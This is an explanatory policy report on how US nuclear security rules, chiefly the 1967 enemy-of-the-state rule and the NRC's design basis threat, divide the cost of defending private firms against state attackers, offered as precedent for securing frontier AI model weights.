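# Who Pays for Defense Against State Attackers: Nuclear and Defense-Industry Precedents

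## Private firms as targets of foreign states

Private companies in the United States hold many assets that a foreign government might want to steal or destroy. Power companies run nuclear reactors, manufacturers make parts for weapons with secret designs, and a few technology companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Like any business, they guard against burglars, vandals and dishonest staff. A state attacker is a foreign government, or a group working for one, that tries to steal, alter or destroy an asset. It is much harder to stop because it can spend years on one target, intercept communications, recruit employees and, in the extreme case, send soldiers. Few companies could afford to defend against one alone.

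The US government has dealt with this problem for decades and has divided the cost differently for reactors, weapons-grade nuclear material and defense contractors. Those arrangements are the obvious precedents for AI developers, which have begun to hold something foreign states want and have much less history to draw on.

### What a state could want

The main worry with a reactor is sabotage. A state attacker could want to release radiation or cut off a region's electricity, and could attempt either from outside the site. Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a reactor shuts down. The pumps that cool it normally run on grid power, with diesel generators as a backup, so an attack on distant power lines can endanger the plant. Ukraine has faced this risk for years. *"Nuclear safety" warning as strikes cause Chernobyl power reductions* (Cook, 2026) reports that the Russian-held Zaporizhzhia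 plant lost all outside power for more than 12 hours in early November 2026. Four diesel generators ran its essential safety systems, and the plant later dropped to two to save fuel.

Ukraine is not the only case. In May 2026 a drone damaged a generator outside the inner perimeter of the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates, according to World Nuclear News' *Military action near nuclear plants puts external power needs in spotlight* (2026). Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, also mentioned drone damage near Iran's Bushehr plant. None of these incidents released radiation, and Grossi saw no need for a big overhaul of safety standards, though he expected another look at how outside power lines reach the plants. These plants are in or near war zones, and none belongs to a private US company. But American reactors also depend on the grid, and their owners cannot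 realistically guard a whole transmission network, even if they can stock more diesel fuel.

A US firm that makes classified weapons parts is a cleared contractor, a company that the US government has approved to hold classified information. A foreign government that gets the firm's drawings of a missile's guidance unit can copy the unit or work out how to defeat it. A government that can tamper with the parts can make the missile fail.

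The third kind of holder is the frontier AI developer, which trains the most capable AI models. A thief would most want to copy a model's weights, the numbers that it learns in training and that encode what it can do. RAND, a nonprofit research organization, explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the weights are the end product of the computing power, data and research that make a model expensive. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids those expenses but still needs computers to run the model, and RAND put the cost of running it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, its structure before training, which the weights themselves may reveal.

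Theft of this kind is also hard to undo because the developer has no way to recall the stolen copy. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a conference talk on protecting data centers and weights, added that thieves can remove the model's safety training and that the developer loses all control over who uses the copy and for what.

Distillation copies some of a model's abilities through its ordinary interface, which is easier than stealing its weights. Six China-based companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, sent millions of requests to US models and used the answers to build their own, according to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies judged that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. It is not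 clear that the government directed them, so they may not count as state attacks, but they show how much effort foreign rivals will put into even an approximate copy.

States may also want the know-how. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a valuable training technique can leak in a brief conversation, whereas stealing weights means copying a huge file. The technique is worth less to a thief who lacks the computing power, data and engineers to use it.

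AI developers may also face sabotage, though the evidence for this consists of forecasts and arguments. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for defending AI developers against the strongest states, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect governments to have strong reasons either to acquire models that can automate AI research or to keep rivals from having them. Thiergart had argued in a talk that a country that has already caught up with a rival gains little from stealing the rival's model, but might gain a great deal from damaging it if AI has just begun to speed up its own development and the rival cannot make up the lost weeks.

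### Duty, payment and loss

Arguments about protecting such assets often conflate who has the duty to defend them, who pays for the defense, and who bears the loss if it fails.

The duty to protect a secret, the cost of protecting it and the harm from its theft can fall on different parties. For example, a firm that machines classified parts for a submarine must protect the drawings as a condition of seeing them. Taxpayers largely pay for that protection, because the firm can recover the cost of guards and locked rooms through its government contracts. If a foreign intelligence service copies the drawings anyway, the firm may lose business, but the worst of the loss falls on the navy and on the submarine's crew, because an enemy now knows how to find them.

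Under a 1967 regulation known as the enemy-of-the-state rule, the owner of a nuclear reactor need not provide defenses specifically against attacks by enemies of the United States.

Who has a duty to defend a firm against foreign states, who should pay, and who is able to do the defending are separate questions. Even if defense is the government's job, it does not follow that taxpayers must cover every fence and camera. A profitable company that ought to pay its own way may still be unable to defend itself, because a private firm has no legal power to tap a foreign spy's telephone, however much it spends.

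### Who can pay, and by what route

The cost of defending a company falls on its owners if it comes out of profits, on its customers if the company raises prices to cover it, and on taxpayers if the government spends public money on the defense. These groups can overlap. When the government is the customer, as it is for the submarine parts, taxpayers pay the higher price.

A government can help protect a firm in four ways. With a contract payment, it buys something from the firm at a price that includes the cost of security. With a grant, it gives the firm money for security without buying anything. With support in kind, it provides security services instead of money. With direct defense, it uses its own forces or agencies to stop the attacker, and the firm neither buys nor runs that part of the protection.

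Proposals for AI developers already draw on several of these routes. In another RAND report, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) suggest that the government could share intelligence with developers and give them more access to its staff vetting programs and its penetration testing, in which hired or official hackers try to break in to find weaknesses. All of this is support in kind. Thiergart also proposed funding, as well as attack exercises run by the intelligence agencies. In her talk, she also suggested rewards for developers that reach a given level of security, such as cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations, which do not fit neatly under any of the four routes.

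### Why a firm spends less than the public would want

An external cost is a harm that one party's decision imposes on others and that the party does not have to pay for. Security decisions often create such costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that the theft of an asset would cost its owner $1 billion and everybody else $9 billion, and that a $200 million security program would cut the chance of theft by ten percentage points. The program is worth only $100 million to the owner, so a sensible owner turns it down. It is worth $1 billion to everyone combined, five times its price. Even a careful owner with enough money would make this choice, because firms weigh their own losses and most of the losses here fall on others.

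Mitch and colleagues found this reasoning behind US security rules for chemical plants and nuclear reactors, where a breach can hurt the public more than it hurts the firm. More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical site. Mitch and colleagues add that AI developers also face competitive pressure. A company that slows its work to improve security may fall behind one that does not, so each has a reason to limit its security spending unless it trusts the others to spend as well.

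Mitch and colleagues set out the case on the other side. AI developers already have strong commercial reasons to protect models that cost them so much, several have published security commitments, and many are rich enough to act without public help. These points are true, but they only give a company reason to protect what it stands to lose itself. Whether that is enough depends on how much of the harm would fall on outsiders, which nobody can measure for AI as they might for a chemical plant. Mitch and colleagues concede that there is little precedent for a security lapse at an AI company doing great damage to society. A reader who thinks a stolen model could help kill large numbers of people will expect far more harm to outsiders than one who expects mainly lost sales.

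Even a huge external cost does not settle who should pay. The government can close the spending gap by ordering the firm to spend more, in which case its owners and customers pay, or by spending the money itself. The regimes that Mitch and colleagues studied include both penalties for firms that fall short and rewards for firms that comply, such as eligibility for government contracts.

### RAND's five security levels

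The cost of a defense depends on which attackers it has to stop. The usual security scale for AI developers is the one RAND published in 2024, which runs from security level 1 (SL1) to security level 5 (SL5). RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defined each level as the security needed to stop the matching class. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept these classes in 2026.

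| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources and much better access |
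| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources such as legal cover |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades |

State attackers first appear at SL4, and the step up from SL3 is larger than one would expect from their budgets. RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building, and judged eight of them probably out of reach for any attacker below the state classes. A state can also reuse a way into widely used software against many targets, so attacking one more company may cost far less than building the whole capability did.

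SL4 and SL5 differ in how much priority the attacker gives the target, as well as in the attacker's skill. The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, but they reserve SL5-type operations for the handful of targets that matter most to them. A developer deciding between the two levels is therefore partly guessing how badly a foreign government wants its model.

RAND defined an SL4 system as one that "can likely thwart" most attacks of the relevant kind. For SL5, it required only a plausible claim that the system could do so. The experts it interviewed largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The levels describe what it takes to stop an attacker. They don't specify which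 level a given developer has a duty to reach or who should pay for it.

In 2024, RAND found SL5 impossible to achieve and expected that implementing all the SL5 measures would probably require help from the national security community. Current best practice at AI developers still falls short of SL5, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the web page of an industry group that wants US developers to have the option of reaching it. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that two leading developers are at or just below SL3.

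Money alone may not close that gap. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, written for the same task force, is meant to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, but it leaves open whether a private company can vet its own staff well enough to keep out a foreign government's agents. If it can't, developers may first need classified contracts, shared intelligence or a new law. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also expect the top levels of protection for training know-how to involve isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel and conversation. These measures would slow a developer's research, putting it at a disadvantage if its rivals accepted no such limits.

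## The 1967 rule excusing reactor owners from defending against enemy states

Reactors are the clearest case of the US government relieving private firms of a duty to defend against foreign states. The relief comes from the enemy-of-the-state rule, a single sentence in federal regulations (10 CFR 50.13). The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which licensed reactors at the time, adopted the rule in 1967. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over reactor licensing in 1975 and still applies it.

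### What the rule excuses

The rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *§ 10.50.13 Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, covers anyone applying "to construct and operate a production or utilization facility" or to amend a license for one. In practice, a utilization facility is a reactor. Production facilities include plants that make or separate plutonium. The rule doesn't cover factories that make nuclear fuel, a few of which hold weapons-grade uranium, because they have a different kind of license.

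Read literally, the rule excuses companies that already hold a license (licensees) only when they apply to change it. The NRC treats them as covered anyway. *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the NRC's rule on the attackers that nuclear sites must be ready for, describes section 50.13 as a decision not to make licensees defend against enemies of the United States.

An applicant does not have to provide "design features or other measures" against an enemy's attack. Design features are parts of the plant, such as thicker concrete around the reactor. "Other measures" is broad enough to include guards, fences, cameras and staff vetting. If the rule ended there, an owner could refuse almost any security measure by arguing that it might also hinder a foreign power.

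The words "for the specific purpose of protection" make the excuse much narrower. An owner need not build something solely to stop an enemy of the United States, but must still build whatever the NRC requires for another reason. For example, an owner must still put up a fence required to keep out vandals, even though it will also slow down a foreign saboteur. The rule also doesn't prevent owners from spending more.

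The rule excuses owners from defending against enemy "attacks and destructive acts, including sabotage, directed against the facility". These include an airstrike and sabotage by a reactor operator whom a foreign intelligence service has recruited. An attack on distant power lines is a harder case, because it may endanger a plant without being directed against it. Read literally, the rule does not excuse the owner in that case. This seldom matters, since plants need backup power for storms and ordinary grid failures.

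A separate clause excuses the applicant from protecting the plant against the "use or deployment of weapons incident to U.S. defense activities". An owner does not have to plan for a stray American interceptor missile or an accident at a nearby military air-defense battery. In *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), a federal appeals ruling on reactor security, the Ninth Circuit paraphrased this clause as if it excused owners from using such weapons themselves, but the clause concerns the weapons' effects on the plant.

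Companies planning new reactors can now apply under Part 52, a different set of regulations that lets the NRC approve a site or a standard design before anyone orders a plant. The NRC's *§ 52.10 Attacks and destructive acts* (2007) repeats both exclusions in the same words and extends them to applicants for those early approvals, so a firm that designs reactors but never owns one gets the same relief as a utility.

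The text of section 50.13 has not changed since 1967. CustomsMobile's *§ 50.13 Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), a copy checked in December 2025, lists the Federal Register notice of September 26, 1967, as the only source, and any later amendment would appear beside it. In mid-2026 the eCFR, the government's online edition of the code, still listed the section under the same title in *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* and its newer counterpart in *Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals for Nuclear Power Plants*. In June 2026 the eCFR also carried a notice that pending documents would modify Part 50, but that part runs from section 50.1 to section 50.160, so the notice alone does not show that section 50.13 will change.

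### Turkey Point and the fear of Cuba

In early 1966 Florida Power & Light asked the AEC for permission to build two reactors at Turkey Point, on Biscayne Bay about 25 miles south of Miami. Cuba was a short flight away, and the missile crisis had taken place less than four years earlier. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident representing himself, asked to take part in the licensing case because he feared a bombing attack on the reactors.

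The D.C. Circuit's *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), the appeals court ruling that ended the dispute, sets out Siegel's argument. He pointed to Cuba's closeness, its Communist government and the instability of its leader. He also argued that the Commission should consider how likely an attack was between 1970 and 2011, when the company expected to run the reactors, rather than the state of the world in 1967.

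The hearing board admitted Siegel to the proceeding but did not know whether it could consider enemy attack, so it asked the Commission on February 14, 1967. Five days earlier, the Commission had approved a proposed rule codifying its existing practice of requiring no special features against enemy attack. The Commission sent the board a copy and told it not to consider the subject. When Siegel later tried to cross-examine witnesses about an attack, the board stopped him. It then approved the construction permits and stated expressly that it had not considered enemy action.

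Siegel opposed the rule as well as the permits. He wrote to the Commission in March asking for a formal public hearing on the proposal, according to the full opinion, available as Syfert's *Paul Siegel v. Atomic Energy Comm'n*. The Commission refused but offered him a meeting with its director of regulation, which he did not accept. It adopted the rule on September 19, 1967, effective October 26.

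The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed the Commission to license a reactor only if the plant would not harm "the common defense and security" or public health and safety. Siegel argued that nobody could judge either point for a reactor within bombing range of Cuba without considering bombs. The judges read both phrases more narrowly. In their view, Congress had used the first to keep nuclear material and secrets out of disloyal hands and to make sure the military had the material it needed, and the second to deal with industrial accidents. An applicant had to show that the plant was safe from "his own treachery, negligence, or incapacity", but Congress did not expect him to prove that it could withstand whatever weapons a foreign enemy might have in 1984. The Commission had in effect decided that such a burden would stifle civilian nuclear power altogether, and the judges saw no conflict between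 that decision and the Act's purposes.

Siegel lost on every point in August 1968. The court relied on what it called the virtually unique freedom that Congress had given the Commission. It held that the Commission was allowed to leave enemy attack out of licensing, not that it was right to do so. The Commission has since lost some of that freedom. In 2009 the Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that the very broad discretion recognized in Siegel's case "would not apply today". By then the NRC had written its own design basis threat, the official description of the attackers a nuclear site must be able to defeat, and Congress had ordered the agency to revise it.

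### The Commission's reasons

The Commission explained its reasoning twice, in an August 1967 order on the Turkey Point permits and in the September notice that accompanied the final rule. Syfert reproduces the court's summary of the order and the court's long quotation from the notice.

Its main argument was that defending the country against hostile acts is the job of the military and the agencies responsible for internal security. It is hard to dispute that they should do the fighting, since a utility has no fighter aircraft or spies in Cuba and nobody would want it to have them. But the argument is much less complete on who should pay for defense. The August order noted that when the military handles defense, all citizens share the burden. That principle would support using taxes to pay for a thicker wall at Turkey Point as readily as for a fighter squadron in Florida, and it gives no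 reason to leave the wall unbuilt.

The Commission also argued that a reactor is in the same position as any other structure vital to the economy, and that the risk of an attack on it is "shared by the nation as a whole". The comparison holds for the loss of electricity, but a bombed reactor, unlike a bombed steel mill, may also release radiation, which would fall mostly on the people living nearby. The company also chose the site, and an owner who never has to consider foreign attack has no reason to prefer a safer location, even where moving would cost little.

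The Commission also wrote in the notice that features that could protect a reactor against "the full range of the modern arsenal of weapons" were not practicable. That was surely true in 1967, when the arsenal included hydrogen bombs, and it is still true. But it does not show that stopping some of those weapons is impracticable, so it is a good reason for a narrower rule than the one the Commission wrote. The rule excuses owners from cheap measures against an enemy as well as hopeless ones, and it covers sabotage, which may involve no weapon at all.

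The NRC later drew this distinction itself. In 1994, after an intrusion at a nuclear plant and the 1993 truck bombing of the World Trade Center, it required plants to install barriers against vehicles. The nuclear industry objected that the 1967 rule exempted it. According to the Ninth Circuit, the NRC answered that building a vehicle barrier is far more practical than defending against a missile, and that the rule was meant to spare owners work that belongs to the defense establishment. In 2009 the NRC went further and required applicants for new reactors to assess how well their designs could avoid or limit the damage from a large airliner. Some hardening is evidently practicable, particularly if engineers plan for it before construction.

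The August order added that a civilian company cannot accurately predict how an enemy would attack, that much of the relevant information is secret, and that discussing the rest at a public hearing would be unwise. These are strong reasons not to let a hearing board in Florida take evidence on Cuban bombers, but a regulator could still set a standard in another forum. The NRC has reviewed threats with the intelligence and law enforcement agencies since 1979. It publishes a general description of the attackers and keeps details such as their weapons in documents that only people with clearance and a need to know can read.

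Regular reviews also partly answer Siegel's worry about 2011. Nobody has to foresee an enemy's weapons forty years ahead if the regulator can change the requirements as the weapons change. This works for guards and procedures, which an owner can alter within months, but poorly for the building, which is hard to thicken once the reactor is running. The difficulty of prediction therefore remains a fair objection to requiring buildings designed for a distant and unknown war.

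### Who counts as an enemy

The regulation does not define "enemy", but it includes the phrase "whether a foreign government or other person", so an enemy need not be a state. On a broad reading, al-Qaeda is plainly an enemy of the United States, and a reactor owner does not have to take specific measures against it. On a narrow reading, the rule applies only to foreign armed forces and their agents, and terrorists are criminals whom the owner must keep out. The choice of reading made little practical difference in 1967, but after the attacks of September 11, 2001, it could determine how much every plant in the country had to spend on security.

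The NRC had an early chance to clarify the law in 2002, when it agreed to decide whether the Atomic Energy Act or environmental law required it to consider terrorism in licensing cases. But the chance was lost when the state of Utah, which had raised the issue in one of those cases, dropped its claim under the Atomic Energy Act and relied on environmental law alone.

The argument resumed when the NRC revised the design basis threat, and the agency summarized the comments in its 2007 final rule. Some critics called the phrase "enemy of the state" too ambiguous to justify leaving plants without defenses. Others complained that the NRC had not explained where an organization like al-Qaeda belonged, since its 1994 description of an enemy seemed to include one. Industry groups said the existing threat was already the largest that a private guard force could reasonably face, and that anything bigger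 would conflict with the same regulation, section 50.13.

The NRC declined to say who counts as an enemy. It replied that the AEC had aimed the 1967 rule mainly at attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out. The design basis threat describes what attackers can do, whoever they are and whoever sent them. An owner may therefore not have to defeat a very strong attack, even if it does not come from an enemy of the United States. The NRC may also require owners to prepare for stronger attackers without breaching the 1967 rule, especially if private guards gain better means of stopping them.

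This is a sensible way to run a guard force, since a guard cannot check the nationality of somebody cutting through a fence, but it fits the rule's text less well. "Other person" and "including sabotage" would be odd phrases in a rule only about attacks that only a foreign army could mount.

The rule has less practical effect when reactor owners must already defend against terrorists. Suppose a foreign intelligence service sends four armed saboteurs to a reactor. By its wording, section 50.13 excuses the owner from any measure aimed specifically at them. But if the owner must be able to stop four terrorists with the same weapons and training, it has already paid for a defense that should stop the foreign team. The rule saves the owner money only on measures needed solely against stronger, state-like attacks.

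Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a California nuclear safety group, challenged the 2007 rule in court, largely because it did not require plants to defend against air attacks like those of September 11. In its brief, Public Citizen also objected to the underlying standard, arguing that a plant's protection should not be limited to threats a private guard force can reasonably be expected to defeat. The argument has some merit, because a standard based on the guards' abilities can help a regulator decide what is fair to ask of the owner without showing whether the plant's neighbors are safe.

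The Ninth Circuit upheld the rule. All three judges accepted the NRC's standard, and two of them accepted its treatment of air attacks. The majority reasoned that an aircraft flown into a plant is more like a missile than a truck. It leaves no surviving attackers for the guards to fight, and only anti-aircraft weapons, which private guards may not have, can stop it. The majority therefore found that the reasoning behind the 1967 rule applied to terrorists in aircraft. It did not decide whether terrorists are "enemies" under section 50.13, and the wording has remained open since 1967.

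### What the rule leaves undone

Section 50.13 relieves reactor owners of a duty without assigning it to anyone else. The AEC described the country's defense and internal security forces as the basic safeguard against an enemy. But the regulation does not require the Air Force to protect any plant, and it neither sets aside money for protection nor fixes a level of protection that people living near a reactor can count on. Taxpayers may pay for a plant's protection through the defense budget if the government decides the plant is worth defending. Otherwise nobody pays, and the people nearby bear the risk.

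The NRC also cannot order anyone else to defend the plants. Several commenters told it in 2007 that if guards could not stop an air attack, the government would have to take over plant security. The NRC answered that it has no authority to arrange this and cannot demand that the military deploy troops. It also thought such measures unnecessary, partly because two sets of staff answering to different bosses could confuse the people trying to keep a reactor safe during an attack. Other commenters wanted a clear line between the owner's responsibility and the government's. The NRC considered a fixed line neither possible nor desirable, and preferred joint planning in which everyone contributes what they have. That is probably how an actual emergency would be handled, but without a fixed line, each side has a reason to wait for the other to budget for a particular defense years beforehand.

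It is also uncertain who would pay for the damage from a successful attack. Siegel had pointed to the Price-Anderson amendments of 1957, which arranged private insurance and government compensation for people harmed by a reactor accident. The amendments excluded claims arising from an act of war, although a congressional committee expected them to cover sabotage that could be shown not to be an act of war. Siegel took this as a sign that Congress had sabotage in mind when it regulated reactors. Syfert records that the court found this very slender support, because a compensation scheme need not address the same risks as a licensing hearing. Under the exclusion, Miami residents could not have relied on the scheme after a Cuban air raid, and would have had to hope that Congress voted them other compensation.

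Owners do buy some protection against states, because they have to protect their plants against accidents. The AEC pointed out in 1967 that a reactor's massive containment and its systems for rapid shutdown could also help in an attack. Backup generators help whether a storm or a missile has cut the power lines. In February 2002 the NRC ordered owners to work out how they would use existing or readily available equipment to maintain or restore cooling if explosions or fire destroyed large areas of a plant. Inspectors found that plants' responses differed significantly, and the agency issued further guidance. Section 50.13 does not excuse owners from any of these measures, because they all serve a purpose besides defense against an enemy, so owners and their customers pay for them.

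How much such features would help is disputed. The NRC had engineers study a limited number of plants and concluded that an airliner was unlikely both to damage the reactor core and to release enough radioactivity to affect public health. Judge Sidney Thomas, who dissented on this point in the Ninth Circuit, answered that the studies in the court record, some of which the NRC had commissioned, contradicted it. One warned of "serious damage if not total meltdown". Another found that even a light aircraft could cause a meltdown if it hit the control building. The majority noted that the worst case would require several failures at once. Accidents rarely cause the necessary combination of failures, but that is less reassuring against a state attacker, who can study the plant for years and choose which systems to hit.

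## What reactor owners must pay for: the design basis threat

The NRC decides how strong an attack reactor owners must prepare for. Its description of the attackers, the design basis threat, appears in section 73.1 of the federal nuclear regulations. Owners must have guards, barriers and computer security good enough to defeat these attackers, so each capability the NRC adds to the description can raise owners' costs.

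The regulations define one design basis threat for sabotage and another for the theft of material that could be used in a nuclear weapon. Power reactors must defend only against the sabotage threat, because the NRC considers their spent fuel too bulky, hot and radioactive to attract thieves.

### From intelligence reports to mock attacks

NRC staff first review intelligence on what terrorists have done, discussed or trained for, working with intelligence and law enforcement agencies. In its 2007 rule, the NRC explained how it had set the number of attackers after September 11. Its staff measured the size of the groups behind hundreds of terrorist attacks, without excluding the rare very large groups. They also studied terrorists' training manuals and the few known assaults on guarded sites.

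There was disagreement over whether to count September 11 as one attack or four. Nineteen men carried out the hijackings, and several people who commented on the rule wanted plants to be ready for about that many. The NRC replied that one official terrorism report had described four separate but coordinated hijackings, although the FBI had counted a single act by four teams. The choice matters to owners because stopping four or five attackers costs much less than stopping nineteen.

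The commissioners then choose the attackers' attributes. They don't try to cover the worst case, reasoning that there is no limit to the attacks people can imagine, so the choice depends heavily on their judgment. In January 2009 the staff proposed giving the attackers more capabilities, and the proposal failed on a 2–2 vote with one seat vacant, according to press accounts cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, a 2014 overview for Congress.

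Next, the owner writes a security plan for the site. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Physical Protection Requirements at Fixed Sites*, as it stood in July 2026, the owner must at all times be able to detect, assess, intercept and stop attackers up to the design basis threat. The plan must account for the plant's target sets, the groups of equipment that attackers would have to disable together to cause a serious release of radiation. Most of this equipment is in a vital area at the center of the site. A protected area that only some employees may enter surrounds the vital area, and the owner controls a buffer zone beyond that.

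The NRC inspects the plant and, at least once every three years, stages a mock attack in which a trained team tries to reach a target set and simulate its destruction. The NRC designs and grades these exercises, but the industry supplies the attackers. In 2007 Wackenhut managed the attack team and also guarded many of the plants. The NRC therefore included guards from other companies on the team and barred members from attacking the plants where they worked. These precautions reduce the conflict of interest but do not remove it, because a guard company still has a reason to want its own guards to do well.

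In 2012 the NRC ran 23 of these exercises, at 22 power plants and one fuel facility. Eleven turned up deficiencies, most of them minor. In one, the mock attackers damaged or destroyed a complete target set, so a real team with the same abilities might have caused a radiation release.

When an exercise or inspection exposes a weakness, the owner must fix it and keep it from recurring. If the plant could not have stopped the design basis threat, the owner must add protection promptly. The owner pays for the extra guards or barriers, as it does for the rest of the plan.

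### What the attackers can do

The public can read a general description of the saboteurs. Those described in the 2007 rule are considerably more dangerous than those in the previous version.

| Attribute | Before the 2007 rule | Since the 2007 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Number and formation | "Several persons" | One group, several groups, individuals or a mixture, entering at one point or many |
| Skill and commitment | Dedicated, with military training | Also willing to kill or be killed, and aware of which equipment to hit |
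| Insiders | One employee, acting alone or helping outsiders | No stated limit on the number |
| Weapons | Nothing heavier than hand-held automatic weapons | Automatic weapons and possibly others |
| Carried equipment | Explosives and incapacitating agents | The same |
| Transport | A four-wheel-drive vehicle | Land vehicles of any type, and boats |
| Vehicle bomb | In a four-wheel-drive vehicle | On land or water, possibly timed to coincide with an assault |
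| Computers | No mention | A cyberattack |

The number of attackers, their exact weapons and the size of the vehicle bomb appear only in the NRC's secret guidance. These details largely determine the cost of a defense, because a plant that must defend against twelve attackers needs many more guards than one that must defend against four, and a plant must stop vehicles farther from its buildings if the bomb is bigger.

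The guidance is not legally binding, and the NRC can change it without a public rulemaking as long as the new details fit the published description. In 2007, critics of the industry called this secret rulemaking, and industry groups wanted the guidance to be part of the rule so that owners would have a formal say in any change. The NRC rejected both objections, though it had shown drafts to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, and to the states of New Jersey and Illinois. The secrecy is meant to keep attackers from learning how many opponents the guards expect, but it also leaves people living near a plant unable to find out how large a truck bomb the owner must be able to stop.

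### The orders of 2003 and the rules that followed

The NRC set its first design basis threat in the late 1970s and strengthened it sharply after September 11. It began with orders to individual owners, which are faster to issue than a new regulation. On April 29, 2003, it issued one order that revised the design basis threat and another that raised training standards for guards. Owners rewrote their security plans, and the NRC finished approving them on October 29, 2004. By then the plants had more guards, patrols and barriers. They also checked vehicles farther from the buildings and investigated employees' backgrounds more thoroughly.

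In 2005, Congress ordered the NRC to revise the design basis threat through a rulemaking and to consider twelve factors, such as suicide attacks, large explosives and help from several employees. The 2007 rule turned the general features of the 2003 orders into a permanent regulation. After public comment, the NRC made one explicit addition, cyberattacks. It expected the rule to cost existing owners very little, because they had already made the changes under the orders.

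The NRC also skipped the analysis that its rules normally require before it imposes new demands on a licensed plant. It can do so when it redefines the level of protection that the public must have, which lets it raise owners' security costs without showing that the benefits exceed the expense.

In 2009 the NRC updated the defenses it requires at power reactors, the first significant revision in nearly 30 years (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2009). The new rule, which existing plants had to meet by March 31, 2010, required backup power for the equipment that detects intruders and two alarm stations able to do the same work, so that a single attack could not disable both. It also required video recording, protection against boats, and a psychological reassessment every five years for employees in certain critical jobs. Many plants were already doing some of this. The main addition was a detailed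 set of cybersecurity requirements, section 73.54, under which every owner had to submit a plan for the NRC's approval.

### What a private guard force can be expected to defeat

When the NRC announced the 2003 order, it described the new threat as the largest that a regulated private guard force should reasonably have to face under existing law. It kept this test in the 2007 rule.

The test is clearest on weapons. Private guards can generally carry only weapons that civilians can own, so the NRC considers it unreasonable to require them to defeat an attacker whom only military weapons could stop. The NRC could require more if guards got better weapons. In 2005, Congress authorized the NRC to let guards at some sites use machine guns, and the agency completed a rule on such weapons in 2023.

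The test is much less clear about the number of attackers. No law stops an owner from hiring 200 guards, who could defeat a larger force than 20 could. The obvious reason not to require 200 is the cost, but a 1987 court decision, *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*, bars the agency from considering cost when it decides how much protection is adequate. The NRC insisted in 2007 that it had not done so. It said it had relied on threat assessments, its own experience and the legal limits on guards, and that cost might matter only when it compared ways of meeting a requirement. That may be true, but it is hard to see how anyone could decide how many attackers a private company can "reasonably" face without some idea of what it can afford.

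In *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the NRC had set the 2003 threat. GAO found the process generally logical. Trained analysts had based their recommendations on abilities that terrorists had demonstrated, and the final number of attackers was close to what they first proposed. But the staff had changed other recommendations after hearing from the industry, which objected to some of the weapons. NRC officials attributed the changes to further analysis of the intelligence. GAO found that the process made it look as if the NRC had based the threat on what owners were willing to defend against instead of what terrorists could do, but it did not find that the industry had dictated the threat.

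GAO recommended that someone other than the threat analysts collect the industry's views, and that the commissioners have explicit criteria for what is reasonable. The NRC rejected detailed criteria in its 2007 rule, arguing that they would unduly restrict the commissioners' judgment. That may be true, but without criteria an outsider cannot tell whether the commissioners based a decision on the terrorist threat or on budgets.

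In *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), the Ninth Circuit upheld the 2007 rule over one judge's dissent about air attacks and accepted the private-guard test as lawful. The court did not decide whether the secret number of attackers is high enough.

Critics think the design basis threat is too low. According to the Congressional Research Service, they complained that it leaves out weapons terrorists commonly use, such as rocket-propelled grenades, and that a plant is required to keep only ten security staff on duty. The industry answered that its 65 sites employed more than 5,000 security staff, an average of about 75 each. But that average counts all shifts. Covering one post around the clock takes at least four people on 40-hour weeks, so a site with 75 guards will usually have fewer than 20 on duty at once.

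### Who attacks and what they bring

The 1967 rule limits the owner's duty according to who the attacker is, while the design basis threat limits it according to what the attacker can do. Four cases show how the two limits apply together.

| Attack | The 1967 rule, by its wording | The design basis threat |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic extremists with rifles, within the design basis threat | Does not excuse the owner | Owner must be able to defeat them |
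| A foreign enemy's agents with the same rifles and training | Excuses measures aimed only at them | Owner must be able to defeat them |
| Domestic extremists in larger numbers or with heavier weapons than the threat includes | Does not excuse the owner | Owner need not be able to defeat them |
| A foreign enemy's soldiers with such numbers or weapons | Excuses measures aimed only at them | Owner need not be able to defeat them |

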